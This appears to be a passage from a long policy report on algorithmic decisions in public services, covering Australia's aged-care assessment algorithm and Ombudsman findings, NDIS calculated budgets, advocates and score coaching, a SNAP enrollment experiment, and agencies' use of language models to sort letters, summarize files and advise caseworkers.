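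The argument from limited money depends on what overrides would cost. The average gap between neighboring levels is about $9,600 a year, and the government approved 60,709 people for ongoing home care in the first three months of 2026. If assessors had raised one in ten of them by one level, the extra cost would have been about $58 million a year. For a full year of approvals at that rate, it would be roughly $230 million a year. The true cost could be higher, because people stay in the program for years and assessors might raise more than one in ten, or lower, because assessors would presumably reduce some levels too. An annual cap on the cost of overrides could limit the risk, but it would bring back some of the arbitrariness that the department wants to avoid.

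Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament from a minor party, said that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story. Citing figures from Ageing Australia, which represents providers, she said the sector could have served another 30,000 people. Rae blamed limited capacity among providers, who he said had responded to demand more slowly than the government expected. If he is right, higher levels would have given some people budgets they could not spend. But if providers did have room for more people, lack of money was a poor reason that year for refusing to correct a level that was too low.

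Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, compared it with Robodebt, an earlier federal scheme whose automated system miscalculated welfare debts. In February 2026, the independent member of parliament Monique Ryan asked Rae whether his reforms amounted to "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The comparison has political force, but Robodebt demanded money from people, while the IAT decides how much help they get.

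### Bad answers or a bad formula?

When a level seems too low, the assessor may have recorded the wrong answers, or the algorithm may have given the right answers too little weight. In its prepared messages, the department emphasized the assessor's part, saying that assessors played a critical role in achieving good outcomes and that the quality of the result depended on their skill in completing the form. Critics saw this as a way of shifting the blame. HelloCare (2026), a trade publication, complained in June that the government would not say plainly that the tool had a problem, despite mounting evidence of one.

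Some results are surely wrong because of bad answers. Applicants play down their difficulties, and assessors work under pressure, as the department acknowledged in its telephone script. But according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, the Ombudsman found that the department had not made sure that assessment contractors met the quality-control requirements in their contracts. Nor had it verified that every assessor held the clinical qualifications the role requires. The department therefore had little basis for deciding how many bad results were the assessors' fault. The findings are also a problem for those who want assessors to have the final say, because some assessors may not be qualified to have it.

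A fairly simple study could separate the two explanations. A second, experienced assessor would visit a random sample of applicants without seeing the first form. If the second set of answers often produced a different level, data entry would be a large part of the problem. Clinicians who did not know the algorithm's result would then choose a level for each person. If they regularly chose a higher level than the algorithm gave for the same answers, the formula would be the more likely cause, unless the clinicians were more generous than Parliament intended. Ruling that out would require a decision about how much care the program should provide.

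The department also had evidence from successful reviews. Counting the reasons they succeeded, such as a wrong answer, a missing medical report or a change in the person's health, would show where errors arise. But Social Mag reports that the Ombudsman found the department did not make enough use of complaints to detect faults.

### Reviews and waiting lists

By April 2026, some 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment since the new system began. This is a small number, only 1.3 percent even when compared with the approvals of a single quarter. Perhaps most people were satisfied, or perhaps they did not know how the algorithm had reached its result and saw no point in arguing with it. The April critique called the process cumbersome and stressful. Requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and advocacy rose by 50 percent in three months, which suggests that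 more people were unhappy than asked for a review.

The Aged Care Guide published the outcomes of 541 requests, which it appears to have taken from official figures.

| Outcome of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed the decision | 92 | 17% |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

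Where a reviewer ruled on the decision itself, the applicant won some change in 132 of 224 cases, or 59 percent. This high rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and to persist with it. It is unclear what the reviewers changed, but most of the successes on funding levels probably came from corrected or additional information, since the same answers produce the same level on review.

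The withdrawals are harder to interpret because the table doesn't show the reasons for them. Some people may have withdrawn because the department had corrected an error or arranged a new assessment, and others because they were too tired or ill to continue. An agency that wanted to know whether its review process worked would telephone a sample of the 215 and ask why they withdrew.

The number of people waiting for their approved level of help has also grown, from about 100,000 to more than 106,000 in the three months to 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at that date. Figures released earlier in the year showed that over 6,400 people had died while waiting for their funding. Some were very old or close to death when they applied, and many would have died anyway, but the delay left them without help in the time they had left.

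Overrides add no places, although critics often cite the waiting list as a reason to restore them. Under a fixed budget, a larger package for Joan leaves less money for the people behind her, and a higher priority moves her ahead of others.

The two problems can make each other worse, though. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) warned that flaws in the IAT, long waits, higher prices and the structure of co-payments were together too often accelerating people's decline. Someone who waits most of a year for a package one level too small may need a larger one by the time it arrives, and then has to ask for a reassessment and wait again.

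### The Ombudsman's findings

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He said the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the ..." that it had created. The late emails about scenarios and authority are consistent with this criticism but do not prove it.

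Anderson found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result, and said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. These were that agencies should offer a route to review, explain automated decisions in plain language and publish their business rules and algorithms, and that a body should monitor and audit such decisions. According to UA.News, he also found that the department's public statements gave the impression that past trials and consultations concerned the current model.

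A year earlier, a departmental official had reached the opposite conclusion, writing in the email of 19 October 2025 that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box model and was as transparent as the algorithm that funds residential aged care. The disagreement is partly about what "black box" means. The official meant that the method was simple enough for an expert to check, while Anderson meant that outsiders lacked what they needed to check it. A regression equation is easy to follow if its weights are public, but if they are secret, an applicant is no better off than with a model that nobody understands.

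On 6 October, three weeks before the report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The experts could test this by calculating levels by hand from completed assessments and comparing them with the official ones. If the levels matched, advisers could then check whether the software had applied its rules correctly, but not whether those rules gave people enough care.

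Anderson did not settle that question either. EconoTimes reports that his investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life was less careful, writing that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, which is easy to read as a finding about frequency. The investigation is strong evidence that the department could not justify its confidence in the algorithm, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is usually wrong. A future study could find that most of the algorithm's results are reasonable without contradicting Anderson's conclusions about law and administration.

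### Proposals to let a person change the level

By November 2026, almost everyone involved accepted that someone should be able to change some results, but they disagreed about who and how often.

| Proposal | Who would act | When | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | The delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | The department noted the recommendation |
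| Senate committee | A clinician | At the assessment itself | Interim recommendation |
| Opposition's bill | The assessor | Clinical judgment indicates that the result is inaccurate | Not yet law |
| Government's review route | The department, after a referral | Exceptional circumstances | Planned for January 2027 |

The Ombudsman's entry follows EconoTimes, but other outlets wrote that he wanted assessors themselves to have the power to change the result. The difference matters to Joan because the assessor has met her and the delegate usually has not. However, a delegate would see many more cases than a single assessor and might apply the power more evenly. One reasonable option would be for the assessor to propose a level with reasons and the delegate to approve it, as long as the delegate had clinical training.

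The Senate committee's interim report, published in November, made 19 recommendations. HeadTopics reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms. Its members argued that the tools often underassess people's needs. The committee's chair came from the Greens, and the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, also welcomed the recommendation. Senators from the governing Labor Party declined to comment until the final report, which the committee has postponed until November 2027.

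Ruston's own bill would require notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool. HelloCare reports that people assessed since November 2025 could also ask for a reassessment. These reassessments would make the bill more expensive than a power limited to new cases, but without them, two people with the same wrong result could get different remedies because one had applied a year earlier. The Change.org petition claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house. The override was probably not in force in November, since the committee called for a new law that month.

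The government's own route is narrower. In exceptional circumstances, assessors could refer results they considered wrong to the department for review, but they could not change the results themselves. Whoever in the department changes the level will need a legal power that current delegates do not have. Reports differ on whether the government announced this route in July or on 16 October, perhaps because it did so in stages. Anderson doubted that the arrangement would be enough.

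How much the route helps will depend on how the department defines "exceptional". Suppose the algorithm gives 5 percent of people a level that is clearly too low. At the early 2026 rate, that would be about 3,000 people every three months, most of them with fairly ordinary combinations of illness and frailty. If the department treats any clear error as exceptional, it will need enough clinicians to read thousands of files. If it reserves the route for rare diseases and family catastrophes, most of the 3,000 will keep the wrong level. The 5 percent is invented, and the real figure will remain unknown until someone measures the algorithm's accuracy.

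Ministers have promised an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027. Comparing the algorithm's levels with independent clinical judgments, on a random sample of real applicants, would be more useful than examining only the code and the consultation process, which Anderson has already examined. It would also help Parliament estimate how many people would benefit from an override. Unfortunately, the January route will open before then, so the department will have to set its criteria without those results.

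Assessors would probably use an override well when they know a checkable fact that the software lacks, as reviewers did in Sweden and Allegheny County. They might be worse at predicting whether level 4 or level 5 will keep Joan out of a nursing home. The software already prompts for a reason with every override. If the law allowed overrides of the level, the department could study those reasons to find out which questions the form is missing.

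### Calculated budgets in the disability scheme

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, is moving in the same direction. Its planners have traditionally built each budget from the supports they judged reasonable and necessary, using reports from the person's own doctors and therapists. This allowed for individual circumstances, but it also favored people who could afford good reports. Similar applicants could also get very different budgets.

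The government first tried to standardize the process through "independent assessments", in which contractors would assess everyone with a set of standard questionnaires. Disabled people and their organizations objected that a stranger could not understand a complicated disability in a single appointment, and that the real purpose was to cut costs. The government abandoned the plan in July 2021, when state and territory ministers would not support it.

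The current plan keeps the standard assessment but changes the instrument. An assessor will use the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN) to discuss different areas of life with the participant and record how much support they need in each. Software will then turn the assessment into a budget. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes that many people fear "robo-planning". Weisenberger's *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (November 2026) criticized both the disability scheme and aged care for letting unaccountable algorithms judge people's needs.

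The original design also limited what people could do about a budget they thought was wrong. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that agency staff would have no discretion to amend the computer-generated plan. It also reported that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against federal decisions, could send a participant back for another assessment but could not set the budget itself. Parliament changed the scheme's law again in August 2026, so parts of this account may be out of date.

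The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, has replied that people will approve every plan. That may be true and still not answer the objection, because a delegate also approves every aged-care classification but cannot change the level. Participants need to know whether the person who approves a plan can add $10,000 to it if they notice the calculation has missed something.

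A tribunal that can only order a new assessment is in a similar position. Suppose a man needs two people to lift him safely, but the formula allows for only one. If the first assessor failed to record this need, a second assessment might produce a larger budget. If the assessor recorded it but the formula gave it too little weight, the second assessment will produce the same budget, even though the man spent months winning his appeal. A tribunal with the power to set his budget could correct it in one hearing, though this would reduce the uniformity that the new method is meant to achieve.

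The agency could calculate budgets with the formula for a year while planners continued to decide them in the old way, and then publish the differences, including how often the formula gave less and to whom. The aged-care department missed the chance to do this. Taylor Fry considered a similar approach prudent for aged care. It would delay any savings, and the planners' budgets are an imperfect standard, since their inconsistency is one reason for the reform. But participants would see what the formula does before it becomes binding, and the agency would learn which disabilities it handles badly while a planner could still correct the result.

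## What do advocates and other intermediaries add, and where does their power end?

When nobody inside an agency will change a result, applicants often look for help outside it. Helpers range from a daughter who fills in the form to a lawyer who argues before a tribunal. Most of their work happens before any dispute, and much of it involves fitting a person's circumstances into the few boxes that the software reads.

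### The work at each stage

Sorting software cannot help people who never apply, so advocates first have to find them. Near Chennai in southern India, a housing charity sent coordinators door to door in villages of the Irula, an Indigenous people, to learn which families lacked land deeds and which documents they were missing. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) compares this case with applications for public housing and rent vouchers in two cities near Boston, based on interviews there with applicants, case managers, lawyers and housing officials. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, and software might change how people contest them, but people miss letters and misunderstand questions with or without it.

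Next, the helper turns the client's circumstances into answers. If Joan says only that she "manages" in the shower, someone who has seen her on a bad morning can ask how often she skips washing because her hands hurt. But some clients resist sharing information, and *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes frontline workers in Toronto's homelessness system who relied partly on rules of thumb as a result. Clients may also be tired of repeating themselves. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), county workers complained that clients had to reveal the same information over and over.

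Helpers also gather evidence, but a document can raise a score only if it changes the answer to a scored question. The Frisc's *What's Behind the Slow Overhaul of How SF Moves Homeless People* describes Maria Zavala, whose seven-year-old daughter had several operations while the family was homeless in San Francisco. A non-profit told her to submit letters from the hospital. Zavala says the family's score then went down and that the workers blamed the evaluation system. This is one mother's account, and the reason for the drop is unclear.

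During the assessment, a helper can speak up if Joan plays down her falls, though the assessor still chooses what to enter. Afterwards, the helper may recognize a mistake that a first-time applicant would miss. One case manager near Boston noticed that housing staff were asking a client for information that state rules did not require. An undocumented immigrant who could not supply it might have received a refusal and assumed it was correct.

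Appeals require speed and knowledge of what the decision-maker needs to hear. Applicants near Boston generally had 10 days to answer a letter from the housing authority. A tenant who faces losing a voucher because of her behavior may apologize and promise not to do it again. A lawyer would explain that she is in treatment for anxiety and that her doctor will review her medication, which gives the authority a reason to believe the promise. The lawyer may also know that the law requires "reasonable accommodation", an adjustment for a disability, even if the tenant has only described her illness and not used the term.

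One mother in the study successfully appealed a refusal of priority status with her case manager's help, but still did not understand why the authority had refused her. She needed someone who could understand the explanation and act on it, so a better explanation alone would not have been enough. She also said she would not appeal again because, as an immigrant, she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to bother anyone.

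### Whom the helpers answer to

Helpers have interests of their own, which differ with who pays them.

| Helper | What they offer | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent advocate | Takes the applicant's side and follows her wishes | Still needs a funder, and may prefer cases that attract attention |
| Charity that the deciding body pays | Knows the staff and the procedure | May hesitate to criticize its funder or encourage appeals |
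| Legal aid lawyer | Can use the law and take a case to a tribunal | Must choose among clients, and may want a test case when the client wants to settle |
| Relative, friend or neighbor | Knows the applicant's daily life | May want a rest from caring, or control of the money |
| Paid agent | Has time and experience | Earns from applications or awards, so may press weak claims or exaggerate |

Few advocates are completely independent of government. In December 2025, Australian disability organizations criticized the plan for computer-generated NDIS budgets in People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*. The federal Department of Social Services funds these organizations to represent disabled people. This funding did not silence them, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would have been harsher without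 it. An agency can reduce the pressure on advocates to soften their criticism by funding them through a separate body and for several years at a time, so that speaking out does not put their next budget at risk.

A person who helps applicants may also work for the system that sorts them. *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System* examined homeless services in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, in 2019. Of the 27 staff in the study, 21 had more than one role. These roles could include giving people the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, guiding them through the system, sitting in the meetings that matched people with homes, and working for a housing provider. A worker who knows all the steps can give better advice. But someone who both scores and guides a client has a reason to want her score to be high, while someone who works for a housing provider may prefer tenants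 who seem easy to manage. The count indicates how often such conflicts could arise, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on them.

### What a letter and a telephone helper achieved

The best evidence that help changes outcomes comes from an experiment on food assistance in Pennsylvania. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, was worth about $1,500 a year to the average eligible elderly household, yet only 42 percent of eligible elderly people in the United States were enrolled in 2012. The experiment, reported in *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019), included 31,888 people aged 60 or over who had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, but not SNAP, so most of them were likely to qualify for SNAP.

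The researchers randomly assigned people to three equal groups. The first received nothing. The second received a letter saying that they probably qualified and giving a state telephone number, and most also received a reminder postcard. The third received almost the same letter and postcard, but with a number for Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Its staff estimated the caller's benefit, filled in and submitted the application, helped collect the documents and dealt with later questions from the state.

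| Within nine months | No contact | Letter only | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Rejected, as a share of applicants | 23.3% | 26.6% | 25.5% |

Help roughly tripled enrollment, and about 90 percent of the effect remained after 23 months. The offer of help did not bring in more callers, since around 30 percent of people called in both of the groups that received letters. But about 60 percent of callers applied if they reached a helper, compared with 31 percent if they reached the state.

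Applications made with help were no more likely to succeed than those made without it, which suggests that helpers mainly got people to apply at all. But they may also have improved applications while persuading some less committed people to apply, and the two effects could cancel out in the success rate. Rejections in the assisted group were less often for reasons such as residency and more often because the applicant withdrew or missed an appointment.

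The letter cost about $20 per additional enrollee, and the letter with help cost about $60. The $60 average understates the cost per extra enrollee of adding helpers to a letter an agency already sends. For every 1,000 people, the letter alone produced about 47 additional enrollees for roughly $940, and the letter with help produced 118 for roughly $7,080. Enrolling the extra 71 people therefore cost about $86 each, which is still small compared with $1,500 a year in food.

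The people who responded seemed less needy than the 70 percent who never called. Compared with people who enrolled without any contact, they qualified for smaller benefits, were less often ill, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. Some economists have defended tedious applications because they think only people who really need the money will put up with them, while others think the tedium drives away the poorest. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found support for part of each view. Needier people seemed to underestimate what they would gain by more, but making the process easier still mostly attracted people who were better off. A helper who waits for people to call will probably miss many of the worst-off, and the experiment did not test whether visiting people at home would reach them.

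SNAP also has no fixed number of places, so a person who enrolls with help does not take a place from anyone else. But if people on a waiting list for housing or home care received the same letter and telephone number, those who called would move ahead of those who did not, and this evidence suggests that the callers would be less needy. An agency that ranks its applicants therefore has a stronger reason to offer help to everyone, or to start with the people least likely to ask for it.

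### Representation at appeals

A representative's contribution to an appeal is harder to measure. According to People with Disability Australia, 73 percent of the 7,132 appeals against NDIS decisions in the year to June 2025 changed the decision. This suggests that many people with a poor budget would have gained from appealing. But the rate combines people who had lawyers with people who had no representative, so it cannot show how much the lawyers contributed.

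Separate success rates for applicants with and without lawyers would help only a little. Lawyers with too many requests choose the cases they expect to win, so their clients would do better than other people even if the lawyers said nothing at the hearing. Some applicants seek a lawyer because their case is difficult, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. A legal aid office that has to turn people away could draw lots among applicants with similar cases, then follow both those it represents and those it turns away. This would show how many decisions changed because of the lawyer.

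The Boston interviews suggest how representation might work but don't show how often it does. One lawyer taught clients to answer briefly and avoid outbursts because he thought hearing officers tended to believe the housing authority over the tenant. A hearing officer said she decided on legal grounds, not on how people came across. If she is right, coaching clients on their manner matters less than the lawyer thought, though answering the question still makes the facts easier to find.

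### When helpers coach the answers

Workers who use a scoring form every day soon learn which answers earn points. In Los Angeles, staff who gave people the VI-SPDAT described having to decide when and where to assess someone, whether to reveal the score, and how to make the score reflect the person's actual vulnerability. A worker might wait until a client trusts her before asking about drugs, or explain that "risky" includes sleeping beside a highway. She might also hint that a different answer would be more useful.

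On a favorable reading, these workers are making up for the flaws of a crude form. USC surveyed 45 providers from 18 agencies in 2020, and only 13 percent thought the VI-SPDAT worked "very well" for white clients. The figure was 6 percent for Black clients, 5 percent for Native American clients and 4 percent for Latino clients. The survey was small and recorded opinions, so it can't establish how accurate the form was, but it helps explain why staff did not feel bound to read out the questions and write down whatever they heard. The researchers later cut the form from 35 questions to 19. People who had been homeless and others who knew the services reworded most of these to make them clearer and less likely to revive trauma or a fear of stigma. The new wording gives every client some of the help that previously depended on having a tactful worker.

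Coaching can distort the queue even when every coached answer is true. Suppose Ana would score 11 and Ben 10 if they answered fully, but each is too ashamed to mention three things that would count, so the form records 8 for Ana and 7 for Ben. Ben's worker then asks again, more gently, and his score rises to 10. If everyone with 8 or more gets an assessment for permanent housing, this is a clear improvement, because Ben should have qualified all along. But if there is only one home and it goes to the person with the highest score, correcting only Ben's score puts him ahead of Ana, who needs the home more.

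The effect of honest coaching therefore depends on how the agency uses the score and who gets the coaching. Coaching mostly helps when the agency uses a fixed threshold. When the agency ranks applicants, coaching can still help if it goes to the people who hold back the most, for example because they fear the police. But it does harm if it goes mainly to people who are already confident and well connected, because applicants without a helper then fall behind.

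False answers are worse under either arrangement. They also tend to spread, because a worker who refuses to exaggerate sees her clients lose homes to the clients of a colleague who exaggerates. Once enough scores are inflated, the agency may raise the threshold, and then honest applicants fail to qualify. A program that receives only the answers cannot distinguish dishonest coaching from honest coaching.

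An agency could look for an unusually high number of scores just above a threshold and an unusually low number just below it. This pattern would show that workers respond to the threshold, but not that they lie, since a conscientious worker has good reason to recheck the answers when a score falls just short. To find out whether workers are rechecking answers or falsifying them, the agency could have a second worker with no stake in the result interview a random sample of applicants on both sides of the threshold.

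Even when coaching raises an applicant's score, it can lead to a place in a program that does not suit them. County workers in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* said that some people with a score of 10 had gone into programs with a low level of support, because those had more places, and that some had traumatic experiences there.

### Patterns that one applicant cannot see

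Joan knows her own level of home care and perhaps a neighbor's, but an organization that hears from hundreds of people can notice when people with the same problem keep getting the same kind of bad result. Requests to Australia's Older Persons Advocacy Network rose after November 2025, an early sign of trouble with the aged-care algorithm.

Charities for people with a particular illness can be more specific. Motor neurone disease gradually takes away the ability to move, speak and breathe, and people live for an average of 27 months after diagnosis. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) reported that people with the disease were spread across every level of home-care funding. It also pointed out that the assessment included no question about whether a person had the disease or another degenerative condition, so the result reflected how they were on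 the day and not how they would be a few months later.

The second observation is stronger evidence than the first. People in the first months of the disease need much less help than people in the last, so even a perfect assessment would give them different levels. But if an assessment ignores the likely decline, an early patient's needs will soon exceed her budget, and each reassessment takes time when she has little left. To show that the levels were wrong, the charity would have to compare people who are at the same stage of the disease and have similar help at home.

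Advocates also hear mainly from people who are unhappy with the outcome. A charity with 60 complaints about one kind of result can describe the fault and give examples, but it cannot tell whether the fault affects 2 percent of applicants or 40 percent. The agency knows how many people applied but often lacks the detail, so the two would learn most by combining their records. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), for which staff of civil-society organizations examined a benefits tool called Avola, lists a failure to learn from aggregated complaints among the ways such a system can go wrong. An agency that settles each complaint separately may have to correct the same mistake hundreds of times.

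Karusala and colleagues describe a lawyer near Boston who was building a case against a program that landlords used to screen tenants. The program rejected people for no apparent reason, even when they had vouchers to help pay the rent. The lawyer worked with housing charities to find people it had rejected, recruited them for the lawsuit and helped them with their own refusals. The group then tested which kinds of application the program accepted and whether the landlords and the screening company responded to appeals. A single tenant could not have done this, because they would have had no other applications to compare with their own.

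Such work can change a rule for everyone, including people who have no helper. Legal services organizations in the same area used public consultations to reduce how far back housing authorities check an applicant's criminal record. This probably helped more people than spending the same hours on individual appeals would have, although the organizations may have learned which rule to challenge from handling such appeals.

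### What a helper cannot do

An advocate who does not know the rules has to guess which facts matter. Until October 2026, part of the calculation behind Australian home-care levels was secret, so advisers could correct a wrong answer but could not tell whether the correction would change the level. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) asked social counselors what they would need to challenge a program that looks for welfare fraud. The counselors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted short explanations that took account of how a frightened client might react.

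Intermediaries also can't correct a field in the software, pause a decision or see what the caseworker sees, so they have to persuade someone who can. According to a public register of government algorithms, Avola only supports caseworkers, who have the final say. But a civil-society worker who took part in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* noted that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time and have to justify to quality-assurance staff any departure from Avola's recommendation. In such an office, an advocate who asks a caseworker to depart from the recommendation is also asking her to take on extra work and some risk.

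Money limits how many people get any help. An official near Boston said that most legal services for housing concentrated on people who were about to lose their homes, and that fewer helped people whose applications had failed. This priority is sensible because eviction does immediate harm, but it means that someone whom a program wrongly screens out at the start is less likely to find a lawyer than someone facing eviction.

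Some results would stay the same no matter who represented the applicant. MND Australia describes a woman who received much less funding after a new assessment, although her health had worsened. She was reassessed and told that nobody could change the algorithm's result. Disability organizations feared the same for computer-generated NDIS budgets, which the tribunal would not be able to change. They also pointed out that there was no clear guarantee that anyone would consider a participant's written evidence. A good advocate can make sure that every answer is correct and every deadline is met. After that, the advocate can only be honest about the client's chances and take the problem to a minister, a court or a newspaper.

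Some applicants want an advocate with them even when they have no legal defense. One woman near Boston accepted that she had none against losing her voucher, but said that with an advocate beside her at the intimidating hearing, she would at least have kept her dignity.

Agencies could do some of this work themselves. Karusala and colleagues suggest that a program could ask applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them, and request more information when a result falls close to a threshold. Applicants could also name a helper to receive copies of letters, which would matter to someone with only 10 days to reply. These proposals are untested. The request for more information seems the most promising for people like Joan, because it would reach applicants who have no helper and do not know that one different answer would have changed their level.

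## What changes when language models read files and advise staff?

A points form or a forecast turns an applicant's answers into a number. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how words go together, and agencies use it to label letters, summarize files, answer questions and write up interviews. Agencies have mostly introduced it to help staff, and the same official still signs the decision. But she can only base that decision on the information she is given. If a program selects that information, the people who wrote the program's instructions gain some of her authority over the decision, even though no rule has changed.

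### Sorting letters by urgency

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, gets a lot of post that isn't on a standard form. Its software scans about 25,000 of these documents a day, according to the DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record from November 2025. The software converts handwriting to text, removes personal details and looks for eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide risk, domestic abuse and financial hardship. Staff receive a daily list of flagged letters and decide whether to act. Unflagged letters get one of nine labels, such as "change of address", and go to the relevant benefit team.

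The model the department names, BART-large-MNLI, is tiny by current standards and uses a design from 2019, though the department describes it as a large language model. It labels letters without writing any text. For each label, it estimates how likely the letter is to support a statement such as "this letter is about debt".

Before launch, the developers tested the model on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. The department reports that the model passed and that staff checked its output by hand every day once it was running. The department has published no error rates. Two real letters are very few for a system that handles thousands a day. The daily checks would miss a letter from a desperate person labeled "change of address" unless staff looked at unflagged letters too.

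The department has been more open about an older kind of program, which flags urgent messages in the online accounts of people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025) explains that this program adds up weights for particular words and phrases. The department considered language models for the job but does not use them. In 2024, only 15.3 percent of the flagged messages were urgent, and the program found 79.7 percent of the urgent ones. If 2,000 of the roughly 2 million messages a month were urgent, staff would see about 10,400 flags, and about 400 urgent messages would wait in the ordinary queue.

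The true number of misses may be higher. Staff had labeled the training data by looking only at messages with certain key words, so an urgent request in unusual words could count as "not urgent". A language model might do better, because it can recognize distress even when a message uses none of the listed words. Without published results for the letter scanner, nobody outside the department can check this.

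Neither program decides anyone's benefit, and staff still deal with unflagged letters and messages in the usual way. But when a case manager starts with the red flags, the program's output determines who waits, and the people waiting may not know this. According to an internal assessment reported by Toth (2025) in *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks revealed*, people whose letters the department scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". People who did know might state any danger plainly in the first line.

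### Summarizing a file for the person who decides

To summarize a file, a program gives the model the documents and an instruction about what to include, and the model writes a shorter version. The DWP tried this with Aigent, a tool meant to speed up the processing of a disability benefit by summarizing evidence for decision letters. By January 2025 it had dropped Aigent and several other prototypes. The government said such projects were deliberately short, so dropping Aigent does not show that its summaries were bad.

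Suppose Joan's file runs to 60 pages, and on page 41 a physiotherapist writes that Joan nearly fell twice while stepping into the bath. The language model's summary correctly lists her arthritis, her two falls last winter and the fact that she lives alone, but it leaves out the near-falls. The delegate has no reason to turn to page 41. She might have noticed a false statement if it contradicted something else in the file, but nothing alerts her to the omission. She has the same legal power as before, but she decides from a summary that omits a detail that might have changed her mind.

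Language models seem to be poor at picking out what matters in a case file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study at a large Canadian child welfare agency that compared the goals in families' service plans with caseworkers' day-to-day notes. The models could help trace themes through a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the goals, especially in complex cases, because that took judgment grounded in social work practice. Disability files are different, but they also tend to hold many routine notes and a few important ones.

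Clerks also leave things out when they summarize files, but one badly written instruction to a language model can cause the same omission in every summary. Linking each sentence of a summary to its source helps the delegate check those sentences, but doesn't reveal omissions. To test for omissions, a second official could decide a random sample of cases from the full files.

### Answering questions about the rules

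Benefit rules are long, and staff who help people with a dozen programs can't know them all. A chatbot for staff typically searches approved policy documents for relevant passages, and a language model turns them into an answer. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how such answers affect the people who read them. Between May and July 2025, they gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance. The questions were hard because they were based on the kinds of mistakes auditors find in real cases.

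The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. They wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53 to 100 percent. The results therefore depend less on the model generation than most studies' results do. Caseworkers working alone got 49 percent of the questions right. With the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent correct), caseworkers got 57 percent right, and with the most accurate (96 to 100 percent), they got 76 percent right.

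The averages do not show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. For this comparison, the researchers used the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

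Wrong suggestions did little damage on hard questions, because most caseworkers would have been wrong anyway, but on easy questions they misled many who would otherwise have known the answer. By these figures, a chatbot has to be right about 81 percent of the time on easy questions, but only about 17 percent of the time on hard ones, to do more good than harm. The 81 percent figure is rough because it rests on only four questions. Still, the gap suggests that an agency should encourage staff to use a chatbot for unusual cases and discourage them from using it for things they already know.

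For comparison, a real chatbot built by Nava, an American company, answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers also asked some of these questions in open-ended form, which is closer to how caseworkers ask, and the chatbot answered 76 percent of those correctly.

Telling staff to use their judgment is unlikely to be enough. The caseworkers' ratings of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they said they followed it about 70 percent of the time. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65 percent of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues think quoting the policy word for word might help, since a caseworker could then check it, but they had not yet tested this.

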